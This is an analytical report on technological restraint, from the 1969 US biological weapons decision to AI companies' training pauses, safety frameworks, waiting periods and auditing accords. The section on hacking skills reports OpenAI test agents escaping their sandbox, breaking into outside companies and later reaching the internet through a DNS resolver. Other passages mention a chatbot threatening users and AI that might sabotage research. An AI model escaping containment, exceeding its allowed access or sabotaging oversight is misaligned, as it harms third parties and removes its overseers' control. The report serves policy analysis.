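In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defences such as vaccines. The American programme was 26 years old and probably the most advanced in the world, although the government knew too little about Soviet work to say how far ahead it was. The United States destroyed its stockpile over the next few years, and officially it has kept to the decision ever since.

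Unlike Hughes, Nixon didn't make his offer depend on what other countries did. An international treaty banning the weapons came later, opening for signature in 1972 and taking effect in 1975.

Nixon lost little that he wanted by giving up biological weapons. They act slowly and unpredictably, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The military chiefs would have preferred to keep the option of using them, but the Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, supported giving it up. Advisers also pointed out that biological weapons were cheap, and that the United States would be safer if nobody had them. If it kept improving them, it might show poorer countries how to get a weapon of mass destruction.

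That last argument was about safety, and it applies to any leader whose rivals can cheaply copy its technology. But the United States made itself safer by abandoning a technology, not by taking time to make it trustworthy.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then secretly expanded its own programme. From 1973 it built up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after one of its scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon's announcement and had assumed the Americans were just hiding their work better.

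The United States therefore lost its lead in biological weapons and didn't find out for well over a decade. It could withstand this because its security depended on other weapons. An AI company that lost its lead in AI would usually have nothing comparable to rely on.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria, and laboratories in California were ahead. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford joined DNA from two viruses in 1972, and a year later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer put foreign genes into bacteria that copied them. Their lead was probably a matter of months, because they published their methods and other good laboratories could follow them.

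Berg had planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a species of human gut bacteria. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he held off. In July 1974 he, Cohen, Boyer and eight other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, or put DNA from animal viruses into them.

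As far as anyone knows, laboratories everywhere complied with the pause. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the pause with rules that required stricter precautions for riskier experiments and kept the most dangerous ones off limits. The US government issued formal guidelines in June 1976.

This is the closest of the four cases to spending a lead on alignment, because the leaders stopped to make their own work safer and then continued. The pause lasted about seven months, near the top of the range in plan C. But the scientists needed most of that time to agree on rules. One of the main safety measures was a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory, and Roy Curtiss's team in Alabama took about another year to develop it. If alignment is similar, a company could use up its whole lead before finishing the most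 useful safety work.

Researchers also gave up fairly little by pausing. The pause covered only some experiments, so they could do others in the meantime. Because the leading laboratories all stopped together, none fell behind the others. There was still hardly any money in the field.

People became less careful once there was money to be made. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, was racing to copy the gene for insulin. It put the gene in a carrier that the government hadn't yet certified as safe, then destroyed the results and started again with an approved carrier. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, didn't legally have to follow the guidelines, because they applied only to government-funded research.

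The scientists at Asilomar also left biological warfare off the agenda. By then, the Soviet weapons programme was beginning to work with the same techniques.

### Did somebody just pick the encouraging cases?

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argues that restraint is fairly common. She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed down because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), human cloning and much medical research. She notes that the US drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A kills about 500,000 people a year. She concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think.

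The obvious objection is that people put these cases on the list because restraint had happened. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* has the same problem, and its researchers had investigated only three of the listed cases by late 2023. They described 11 others, from airships to fracking, only as plausible examples of resisted temptation. Maas, an AI governance researcher, has collected about 160 candidates, many of which still need proper study.

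Even with 160 confirmed cases, we couldn't calculate how often people hold back without knowing how many opportunities they had. The same 160 cases would be 80% of 200 opportunities but only 1% of 16,000. Grace's examples do show that people sometimes resist a valuable technology. Bostrom's six races are a better sample for estimating what a typical leader does, because he chose them for their strategic importance rather than their outcomes. No leader in those races stopped long enough to make the technology safe before continuing.

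In many of Grace's cases, there was also no leader with a rival close behind, and the people who held back often weren't those who would have profited. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls uncertainty about who would gain the biggest reason to doubt its three cases. Geoengineering, for example, might be worth trillions of dollars a year to the world, but no company could collect most of that. Regulators also have a reason to be cautious, since people blame them for approving something harmful and rarely thank them for approving something useful. An AI company, by contrast, expects to earn much of the value of its technology.

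Grace includes nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons on her list, but adds that maybe they aren't useful. That fits Nixon's decision well. But she argues that if a misaligned superintelligence would probably destroy the world, including its makers, it is useless to them too, and they should need little self-denial to leave it alone. This is convincing if the leader thinks disaster is nearly certain, but a leader who puts the risk at 10% and expects an enormous reward for success is in a very different position from Nixon's.

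How much a leader would lose by falling behind also matters. Scott Alexander pointed out in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that coming first with electricity or cars didn't let anyone rule the world, because everybody else soon had them. The atomic bomb was different, since a country either had one or didn't. He thought AI would be more like ordinary technology unless it could rapidly improve itself. But plans for spending a lead mostly concern that exception, so a pause that was safe for biologists in 1974 might not be safe for an AI company during an intelligence explosion.

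### What the cases of restraint have in common

| Case | Lead | What the leader held back | How long | Main reason | What rivals did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British building cuts | 34 months over Germany | One or two big ships a year | About 3 years | Money | Germany built faster |
| Washington treaty | 15 ships under construction | 13 of those ships | Almost 15 years | Money and a treaty | Built few capital ships but more cruisers |
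| Biological weapons | Unknown | All offensive work | Since 1969 | Little military value | The Soviet Union expanded in secret |
| Recombinant DNA | Probably months | Two kinds of experiment | 7 months | Safety | Paused too |

In every case the leader could give something up and still keep what it cared about most. Britain still had the largest fleet, the United States had a navy equal to Britain's and later kept its nuclear weapons, and the biologists had plenty of other experiments to do. Leaders also knew exactly what they were giving up, whereas "slowing down AI" is much vaguer. A government can count battleships, and a biologist can tell whether an experiment puts a virus's DNA into bacteria.

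Leaders kept holding back when their rivals did too, or when they didn't much care whether their rivals did. Britain cared a great deal, and it gave up its naval cuts within about a year of the German Navy Bill. The United States could keep its promise on biological weapons while the Soviet Union was breaking its own, partly because it didn't know about the Soviet violations and partly because it had other ways to defend itself. A frontrunner in AI would probably be more like Britain, since it would care very much about being overtaken.

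Only the biologists paused to make their technology safer. They had noticed the danger themselves, and they and their colleagues would have been among the first people infected. The leaders of AI companies are in a similar position, but the biologists had hardly any customers or investors to lose by stopping for seven months.

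## What have leading AI companies done with their leads?

Leading AI companies have held back finished models fairly often, sometimes for more than six months, despite having many customers and investors to lose. They have delayed training much less often. The clearest cases came in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed training for weeks. Both companies used much of that time to improve security rather than alignment.

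### Before 2026

In May 2021, eighteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced a chatbot model called LaMDA. Google let staff and later some outside testers talk to LaMDA but didn't release it to the public. Managers worried about false and offensive answers, and thought Google had more reputation to lose than a start-up. Two of the engineers behind LaMDA, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, grew frustrated and left to found a chatbot company, Character.AI.

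ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. Within ten weeks Google announced a competing chatbot, Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA. Bloomberg later reported that some employees who tried Bard had asked Google not to launch it, and that one had called it worse than useless. So Google's caution lasted until a rival had a popular product, and it applied only to releases, since Google kept training larger models throughout.

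Anthropic came closer to spending a lead on alignment. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic said that by the time it offered Claude to customers in March 2023, the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It may have given up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot. But it was a small company without a product, so it had no sales to protect.

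OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after more than six months of work on making it safer. It also asked forecasters how the launch would affect competition. They predicted that waiting another six months would help keep the race from speeding up, but OpenAI did not wait. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had already put an early version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February, where it threatened some users.

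In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to aligning superintelligence, over four years. But in May 2024 Fortune reported that the team responsible for this work never received that much and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. Both of the team's leaders left that month, and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products".

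The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If a company's computing power triples every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount is less than 1% of the total three years later.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to look for dangerous abilities in new models, compared with months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had automated many of its tests. That could make up for much of the lost time, but automated tests mostly find problems that somebody has already thought of.

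OpenAI's record fits the idea that a longer lead makes a company more careful. In early 2023 no public model came close to GPT-4, and by 2025 several companies had comparable models. But OpenAI was also releasing models more often, which would have made six months of testing for each one impractical even without close rivals.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the protections they will add if a model has them. Several of these frameworks let the company do less if its rivals do less. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on other developers adopting similar ones. That April, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the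 danger had changed and to announce any adjustment.

Anthropic had added a similar exception in October 2024. It reasoned that if a rival was already creating a serious danger, lowering its own safeguards would add only a little more. This argument is fairly convincing for misuse, because if one company's model will help anybody build a weapon, a second such model doesn't change much.

The reasoning is much weaker for misalignment, because every misaligned model is another chance for something to go wrong. If two companies each have an independent 10% risk of losing control of a model, the risk that at least one does is 19%, so the second company adds almost as much risk as the first.

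Anthropic has also changed its promise to pause:

| Date of policy | When Anthropic would pause or delay | What would excuse it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | If it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time | An extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing recklessly towards catastrophe |
| October 2024 | The same | A rival reaching a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards |
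| February 2026 | If it led the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant | Lack of a significant lead |

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME in February 2026 that the company didn't think unilateral commitments made sense if competitors were rushing ahead. He didn't think it would help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models.

The 2026 version more or less turns the claim about spending a lead into company policy, since Anthropic says it will slow down if it is far enough ahead and the danger is great enough. This may be more believable than the 2023 promise, which would have been very hard to keep with rivals close behind. But Anthropic's own leaders decide whether its lead is significant, and a company that doesn't want to slow down can usually find a test on which a rival scores about as well.

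### Hacking skills and escaped agents

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Selected partners had early access and could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. Rojas reports that a later version, Mythos 5.2, was publicly available by November.

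Those seven months gave defenders a head start on hackers. Like other release delays, they didn't necessarily reduce Anthropic's lead.

OpenAI had a more urgent problem that summer. In July it was testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced one it had not released. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a computing environment closed off from the internet, but they got out and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. OpenAI said the agents had targeted Hugging Face because it might have models and data they could use to complete the test.

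According to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026), hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face before OpenAI discovered it on 20 July and shut it down. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the attack surprised OpenAI officials.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reported that the company's largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August, though smaller runs and tests continued. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave a second reason for slowing down, which was early evidence that another model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety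 framework. By October an outside firm was ranking GPT-6 Astra against rival models, so any delay to its release was fairly short.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the whole field would need shared safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". His position was bolder than the one in *Pacing the Frontier*, in which employees had stressed the pressure not to slow down alone.

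The new security measures failed after about a month. On 20 September an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no internet access reached a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, a service that turns website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI paused training again, and one of its researchers, Micah Carroll, wrote that the company had stopped running its most capable models altogether until it had strengthened its systems. This is stricter than delaying a training run, because it prevents researchers from using those models to help build the next one.

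OpenAI's pauses show that a leading company can stop some of its most important work with competitors close behind. They are weaker evidence that it would spend a comfortable lead on alignment. OpenAI couldn't keep its agents under control during its own tests, and it would have had the same reason to stop in second or third place. It was also under intense public scrutiny by then. A company that stops only after an incident would be no help if the first serious incident were a catastrophe.

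### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

Anthropic's announcement is a better test, because by Amodei's account its delay to training wasn't a response to an incident. But he announced several measures at once, and they do different things:

| Measure | What it slows | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay of at least six weeks to pretraining, from November to January | The next generation of models | Securing model weights and improving alignment |
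| Pause in general releases | Sales of new frontier models | Improving misuse classifiers |
| Limits on internal use of one frontier model | Work that would have used it | Further testing, monitoring and controls |
| 14-day waiting period | Capability research using each new frontier model | A first step towards limiting recursive self-improvement |
| Transfer of more than 100 technical staff | Capability work | Alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards |

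Johnson reports that Anthropic delayed some launches after finding that its misuse classifiers weren't good enough for more capable models. These programs check users' requests and the model's answers to block things like help with hacking. The delays should reduce the harm that customers can do, but they don't make the model itself more aligned.

The staff came mainly from the teams working on pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models). In the preceding months, Anthropic had already reassigned dozens of people from those teams indefinitely. Nolan reports that the larger group includes several senior leaders. Moving these staff is probably a more serious commitment than moving the same number of new recruits, because a company would most want experienced people from these teams for its next model.

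Amodei also wrote in a footnote that smaller-scale research was continuing and would let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading in a newly listed company is a poor guide to what investors thought of the delay, especially because rumours were circulating that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. But the rise makes it harder to argue that a public company's share price will inevitably collapse if it announces a delay.

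### What six weeks buys

The AI Futures Project used its model of AI progress to estimate how much Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland's median estimate is two to three days, or about 5–7% of the delay, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

The main reason is that research continues. Anthropic can run small experiments and give its existing models more reinforcement learning, since pretraining is only one of several ways models improve. When the big run starts in January, it can use whatever researchers have learned since November.

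This estimate doesn't necessarily contradict Amodei's statement that smaller research would fall far short of making up the delay, because the two are about different dates. Amodei was presumably thinking about when Anthropic's next model would be ready, and Lifland about when AI would become dangerous. The next model could arrive a month late without much affecting a date several models later.

Six weeks also looks short given the speed of AI progress. METR studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If so, Anthropic could stop for six weeks, work normally for another six, and still make about as much progress as it did in twelve weeks a year earlier.

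The delay may also not have been a change of plan. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be about to spend the time and computing power on the later stages of training anyway, in which case it would give up very little by delaying. Another commenter replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover, somebody inside would probably expose it. That is a fair point about an outright lie, but a whistleblower would find it harder to show that a delay was merely convenient.

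### Why a 14-day wait costs less than 14 days

Anthropic won't use a new frontier model for capability research until 14 days after the model's training ends. Research continues with the previous model during that time, so the company loses only the extra progress it would have made with the new one.

Suppose the new model would let them work *g* times as fast as the old one. During a wait of *w* days, they do work that would have taken *w*/*g* days with the new model. The wait therefore delays them by *w*(1 − 1/*g*) days.

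| How much faster research is with the new model | Cost of a 14-day wait | Cost of a 60-day wait | Cost of a 90-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| 50% | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 100% | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

These delays add up, because the company has to wait again after every new model. If models improve in many small steps, the total delay is roughly *w* × ln *G*, where *w* is the length of each wait and *G* is how many times faster research has become by the end. If research becomes ten times as fast, ln *G* is about 2.3, so 14-day waits cause a total delay of about 32 days, and 60-day waits about 138 days.

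More detailed modelling gives similar results:

| Length of each wait | What it delays | Estimated delay | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | AI as good as top human AI researchers | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14 days | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90 days | AI as good as top human AI researchers | About 2 months | Lifland |
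| 60–90 days | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |
| 60 days | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |

Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's own takeoff model, so the broad agreement between the two sets of estimates isn't surprising. If the model is wrong about how much AI speeds up research, both sets will be wrong in the same way. The two figures for the 14-day wait differ mostly because they measure the delay to different milestones. The company has to wait after each model, and more models come out before superintelligence than before automated research.

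Lifland's figures are medians of very wide ranges. His estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls a generous assumption. If companies could use minor updates immediately, they could get much of the benefit of a new model without formally using it.

The wording of a waiting period therefore makes a big difference. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) explains that one open question is when the clock starts. Developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. If the clock starts with an early checkpoint, the wait could be over before training ends. Anthropic avoids this problem by counting from the end of training.

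Anthropic's rule is looser than annawang's proposal in other ways. It applies only to models that advance the frontier, and only to research aimed at making future models more capable. The proposal would forbid all internal use except safety testing during the wait, and would have developers register each checkpoint with an outside auditor. A ban this broad would be easier to check, since much AI work can serve both safety and capability. A better tool for finding errors in code, for example, would help with almost everything an AI company does.

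A two-week wait may be more useful for vetting a model than for slowing AI down, because it gives safety testers time to find problems before the model starts helping to build its successor. Two weeks isn't long, though, since testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only after two months.

### The case against, and the case for

The mathematician Olle Häggström had previously compared AI companies to somebody driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first call for a slowdown to a suggestion that they drive at 50 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he wrote that a suggestion of 85 km/h would have been a more accurate comparison. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

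Häggström also calculated the total delay the 14-day wait would cause. He supposed that six more generations of Claude would pass before Anthropic lost the ability to stop its AI, and that no progress would happen during each wait, which gives 6 × 14 = 84 days. He meant this estimate to be generous to Anthropic, and it is, because research continues during a wait. If each generation doubled the speed of research, each wait would delay progress by seven days, for a total of 42.

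The AI Futures Project viewed the 14-day wait much more favorably, even though its estimates of the delay are lower than Häggström's. Lifland called the commitment "non-negligible" and thought it would be good practice for longer waits. He was less impressed by the delay to pretraining, and one of his main complaints was that Amodei seemed to rely on domestic measures.

Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay in such a close race. He also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought this was sometimes true. At other times, he wrote, Anthropic hadn't done the right thing, or circumstances had forced its decision.

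Anthropic has a particular reason for wanting to stay in front. Amodei calls its strategy a "Race to the Top", in which it adopts good safety practices and other companies copy them to attract staff and customers. He argues that this works better for the leading company, but admits that it still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz responds that if Anthropic can influence its rivals from second place, it would lose less by slowing down than it might think.

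Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, gave the best defence of Anthropic. He pointed out that critics were focusing on the delay and ignoring the staff transfer and the work on protecting model weights. He also thought that, unless Anthropic believed disaster was nearly certain, it was reasonable for the company to ask for a general slowdown but refuse to stop alone, because a less careful rival might win.

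Dearnaley also suggested that Anthropic was able to slow down because its rivals had problems of their own. OpenAI had lost about as much time that autumn, and he thought Chinese companies were falling behind because distillation had become harder. If he is right, Anthropic slowed down when it had unusually little to lose by doing so. It might be much less willing to slow down if a rival were about to overtake it.

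### Did Anthropic spend its lead on alignment?

Anthropic probably spent some of its lead. Its Claude Fable 5.2 was the best proprietary model on Artificial Analysis's index in early December, and Amodei said Anthropic had chosen to delay training. But the six-week delay is shorter than the two months at the low end of Greenblatt's plan C, and Anthropic expected to make up some of that time. The delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a few days.

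Only part of this went to alignment. The pretraining delay was for both security and alignment, while the release pause was to prevent misuse. OpenAI's pauses were also mostly about security, although it listed alignment research among its responses. Both companies worked on monitoring, which can detect a misaligned model's bad behavior but doesn't make the model better aligned.

Security work can still help with alignment later, because it protects the lead from theft. Six weeks of it could be a sensible way to prepare for a longer pause, if Anthropic is willing to take one.

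The transfer of staff may matter more than the delay. A hundred people do about 12 years of work in six weeks and 200 in two years, but they will only stay that long if Anthropic keeps them in their new roles when it has a new model to finish. OpenAI's promise of computing power for alignment also looked impressive at first, but the team that was supposed to receive it lasted less than a year.

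## What would make a leader more likely to keep its promise to slow down?

A leader is more likely to keep its promise to slow down if outsiders can see whether it is doing so, and if its rivals have to slow down too. By early December 2026, the leading American companies had agreed to hire outside safety auditors, but no law or agreement limited how fast any of them could develop AI.

### Promising now and slowing later

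The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the general problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government that wants to keep people from building on a floodplain can announce that it will never pay for flood defences there. But once people have built houses, the government will want to protect them. People who expect this ignore the announcement and build.

An AI company that promises to slow down later has a similar problem. The promise helps it now by attracting careful staff and reassuring customers and legislators. Keeping the promise requires a sacrifice later, when the company's models earn more and each month of its lead is worth more.

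Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company is deciding whether to promise a four-month pause once its models can automate AI research. If people believe the promise, the company gains 15 points from their goodwill. Later, the models reach that level. A pause would make them safer, which is worth 20 points to the company, but the company would lose 30 points from missed revenue and the danger of being overtaken. If it broke the promise, it would lose 2 points from embarrassment.

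| What the company does | Goodwill now | Result later | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makes no promise and doesn't pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Promises and pauses | 15 | 20 − 30 = −10 | 5 |
| Promises and doesn't pause | 15 | −2 | 13 |

When the time comes to pause, the company already has the goodwill. It would lose 10 points by pausing and 2 by continuing, so it continues. But anyone who foresees this won't believe the promise, so the company never gets the goodwill and ends up with 0 points. If it could bind itself to pause, it would end up with 5.

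A company can therefore sincerely want somebody to force it to slow down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes AI executives and researchers urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. But Alex Bores, a New York legislator, wrote that technology companies often pay lobbyists to oppose what the companies call for in public, and he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits.

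In the example, the company keeps its promise if the penalty for breaking it is more than 10 points. It also pauses if it would lose few enough points by pausing. Suppose 20 of the 30 points it loses by pausing come from the danger of being overtaken. A rule that slows every rival equally removes that 20-point loss, so the company gains 10 points by pausing and would do it without any promise.

Real promises are harder to enforce because they have vague conditions. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reproduces a letter in which Senator Bernie Sanders reminded Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI of their promises to stop. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it would halt further development of a model that reached a "critical" level of capability until it had strong safeguards. Sanders thought that moment had come. OpenAI had just locked down its Astra model because the model might have reached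 that level, but Altman still wanted to release it soon, and OpenAI did so within weeks. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because OpenAI itself decides when its safeguards are strong enough, which also made the promise easy to make.

### Promising to help a rival

OpenAI made a more unusual promise in its 2018 Charter. If a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but it gave the example of a project with a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

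A follower's promise to join the leader could give the leader much more time. Suppose the leader is two months ahead of OpenAI and eight months ahead of everyone else. If OpenAI joins it, the leader's advantage over its nearest rival grows from two months to eight.

OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause. It probably came closest to joining a rival in November 2023, when its board reportedly approached Anthropic about a merger just after dismissing Altman. The board was responding to a leadership crisis, and Anthropic declined.

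The main weakness is that OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough to AGI and careful enough to deserve help. By the time it released GPT-6 Astra, its leaders were talking openly about the arrival of AGI, so it could hardly claim that AGI was far away. But it could still say that it was ahead, or that its rivals weren't careful enough. If two companies both made this promise and each believed it was ahead, neither would stop competing.

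The promise has also become much harder to keep. In 2018 OpenAI was a nonprofit laboratory without a major product, but now it has investors who would lose a lot of money if it stopped competing. An outside panel could decide when the clause applied, but OpenAI would have to agree to that before it knew which rival it might have to help.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei proposed in September 2026 that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. The team would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals and has since begun working with such evaluators.

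Evaluators could verify a slowdown. If a company says it has stopped a large training run, evaluators with access to its computing records can check what its chips are doing. Without evaluators, a rival might learn about a secret run only when the company releases the model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, so finding out about a secret run within a week instead of six months should help. Evaluators also give the company more to lose by breaking its promise, because it can't do so quietly.

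Having evaluators supervise a company works only if they can tell someone outside it what they see. They may also become too friendly with the people they supervise. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners were too deferential to the banks they supervised. Even evaluators who report a problem may not be able to stop it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors.

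A weaker form of outside checking is part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI in general.) The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

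- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives all the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, though the signatories accepted that turning it into law might eventually make sense. President Trump called it morally binding. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

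Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company agreed to hire an outside auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

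The voluntary White House AI safety accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Its signatories wrote that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*), which leaves each company under the same competitive pressure as before. When Gan applied his model of three racing companies to the accord, the companies didn't slow down, because each still gained as much from speeding up.

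Audits could still reduce the risk by making companies work harder on safety. In Gan's model, though, requiring every company to put a quarter of its computing power into safety research only lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, while a common limit on speed lowers it to single digits.

### Rules for every American company

Amodei went further in November 2026 and outlined a law for all frontier AI companies. It would require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, outside testing and a waiting period. The waiting period would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. The government could also block the training, internal use or release of dangerous models.

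Unlike a promise, a legal waiting period begins automatically, so nobody has to decide to stop when the temptation to continue is strongest. It also applies to the company's rivals. Each wait delays progress by less than its length, but the company has to wait again after every new model, so the total delay can be longer than one waiting period.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggested four kinds of rule. They thought the government could start pacing AI with little preparation, beginning with the simplest rule:

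| Rule | What companies would have to do | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporary pause | Stop improving frontier models, for example by using all computing power to serve customers | Works only as a stopgap |
| Compute limits | Use at least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety work that they publish | Research may still be fast |
| Nine-month lag | Use only models that finished training nine months ago for AI research | Auditors must recognise what counts as AI research |
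| Risk cap | Keep existential risk below a set level, such as 1% a month | Nobody can measure the risk well |

The nine-month lag is at least three times as long as the waiting period Amodei suggested as a starting point. It would also delay when the AI systems doing research become capable enough to sabotage that research or make the next model loyal to themselves.

The compute limits would leave a company at most 5% of its computing power for capability research that it keeps private. In Gan's model, racing companies use 50%, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. With 5%, his formula gives about 33 months. Cutting the computing power for research by nine tenths less than doubles the time, because quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research and because companies keep adding chips.

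If the company has to publish the code and results of its safety work, it gains little by disguising capability work as safety work, since its rivals can copy what it publishes. Auditors therefore don't have to decide which research counts as safety and which as capability.

Gan found that the effect would be much larger if every company published its capability research immediately. No company could then get ahead, and in his model they would all slow to the pace a common rule would set, without anybody forcing them. In practice, companies would publish late and keep some things secret, and foreign rivals could read the results too.

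Lifland and colleagues consider a risk cap the ideal option because it would reward companies for finding safer methods. But even a company that stayed just below 1% a month would run a risk of about 11% over a year. People who work closely together already disagree greatly about the overall risk, so they would probably also disagree about whether a company was below 1%.

This difficulty is behind one of the AI Futures Project's disagreements with Amodei, who would block models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland prefers limits on computing power for AI research. An auditor can count chips, but a company in a hurry can argue for months about whether safety has improved enough. Lifland still thinks the government should be able to block models, because that would be better than trusting companies to weigh the risks themselves.

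A law moves the problem of keeping promises from companies to the government, which may also be reluctant to give up a lead. A draft executive order in May 2026 would have given the government 90 days to review powerful models before release. Trump put off signing it after the industry and Sacks objected, and the final order cut the period to 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. He had told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). The President treated the lead as a reason to do less safety testing, whereas plans for spending a lead assume the opposite.

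### Why companies ask for legal cover

American antitrust law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrict competition. If two carmakers agreed to delay their new models, courts would probably treat them as a cartel. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to delay new AI models could look much the same to a court, even if both companies did it for safety.

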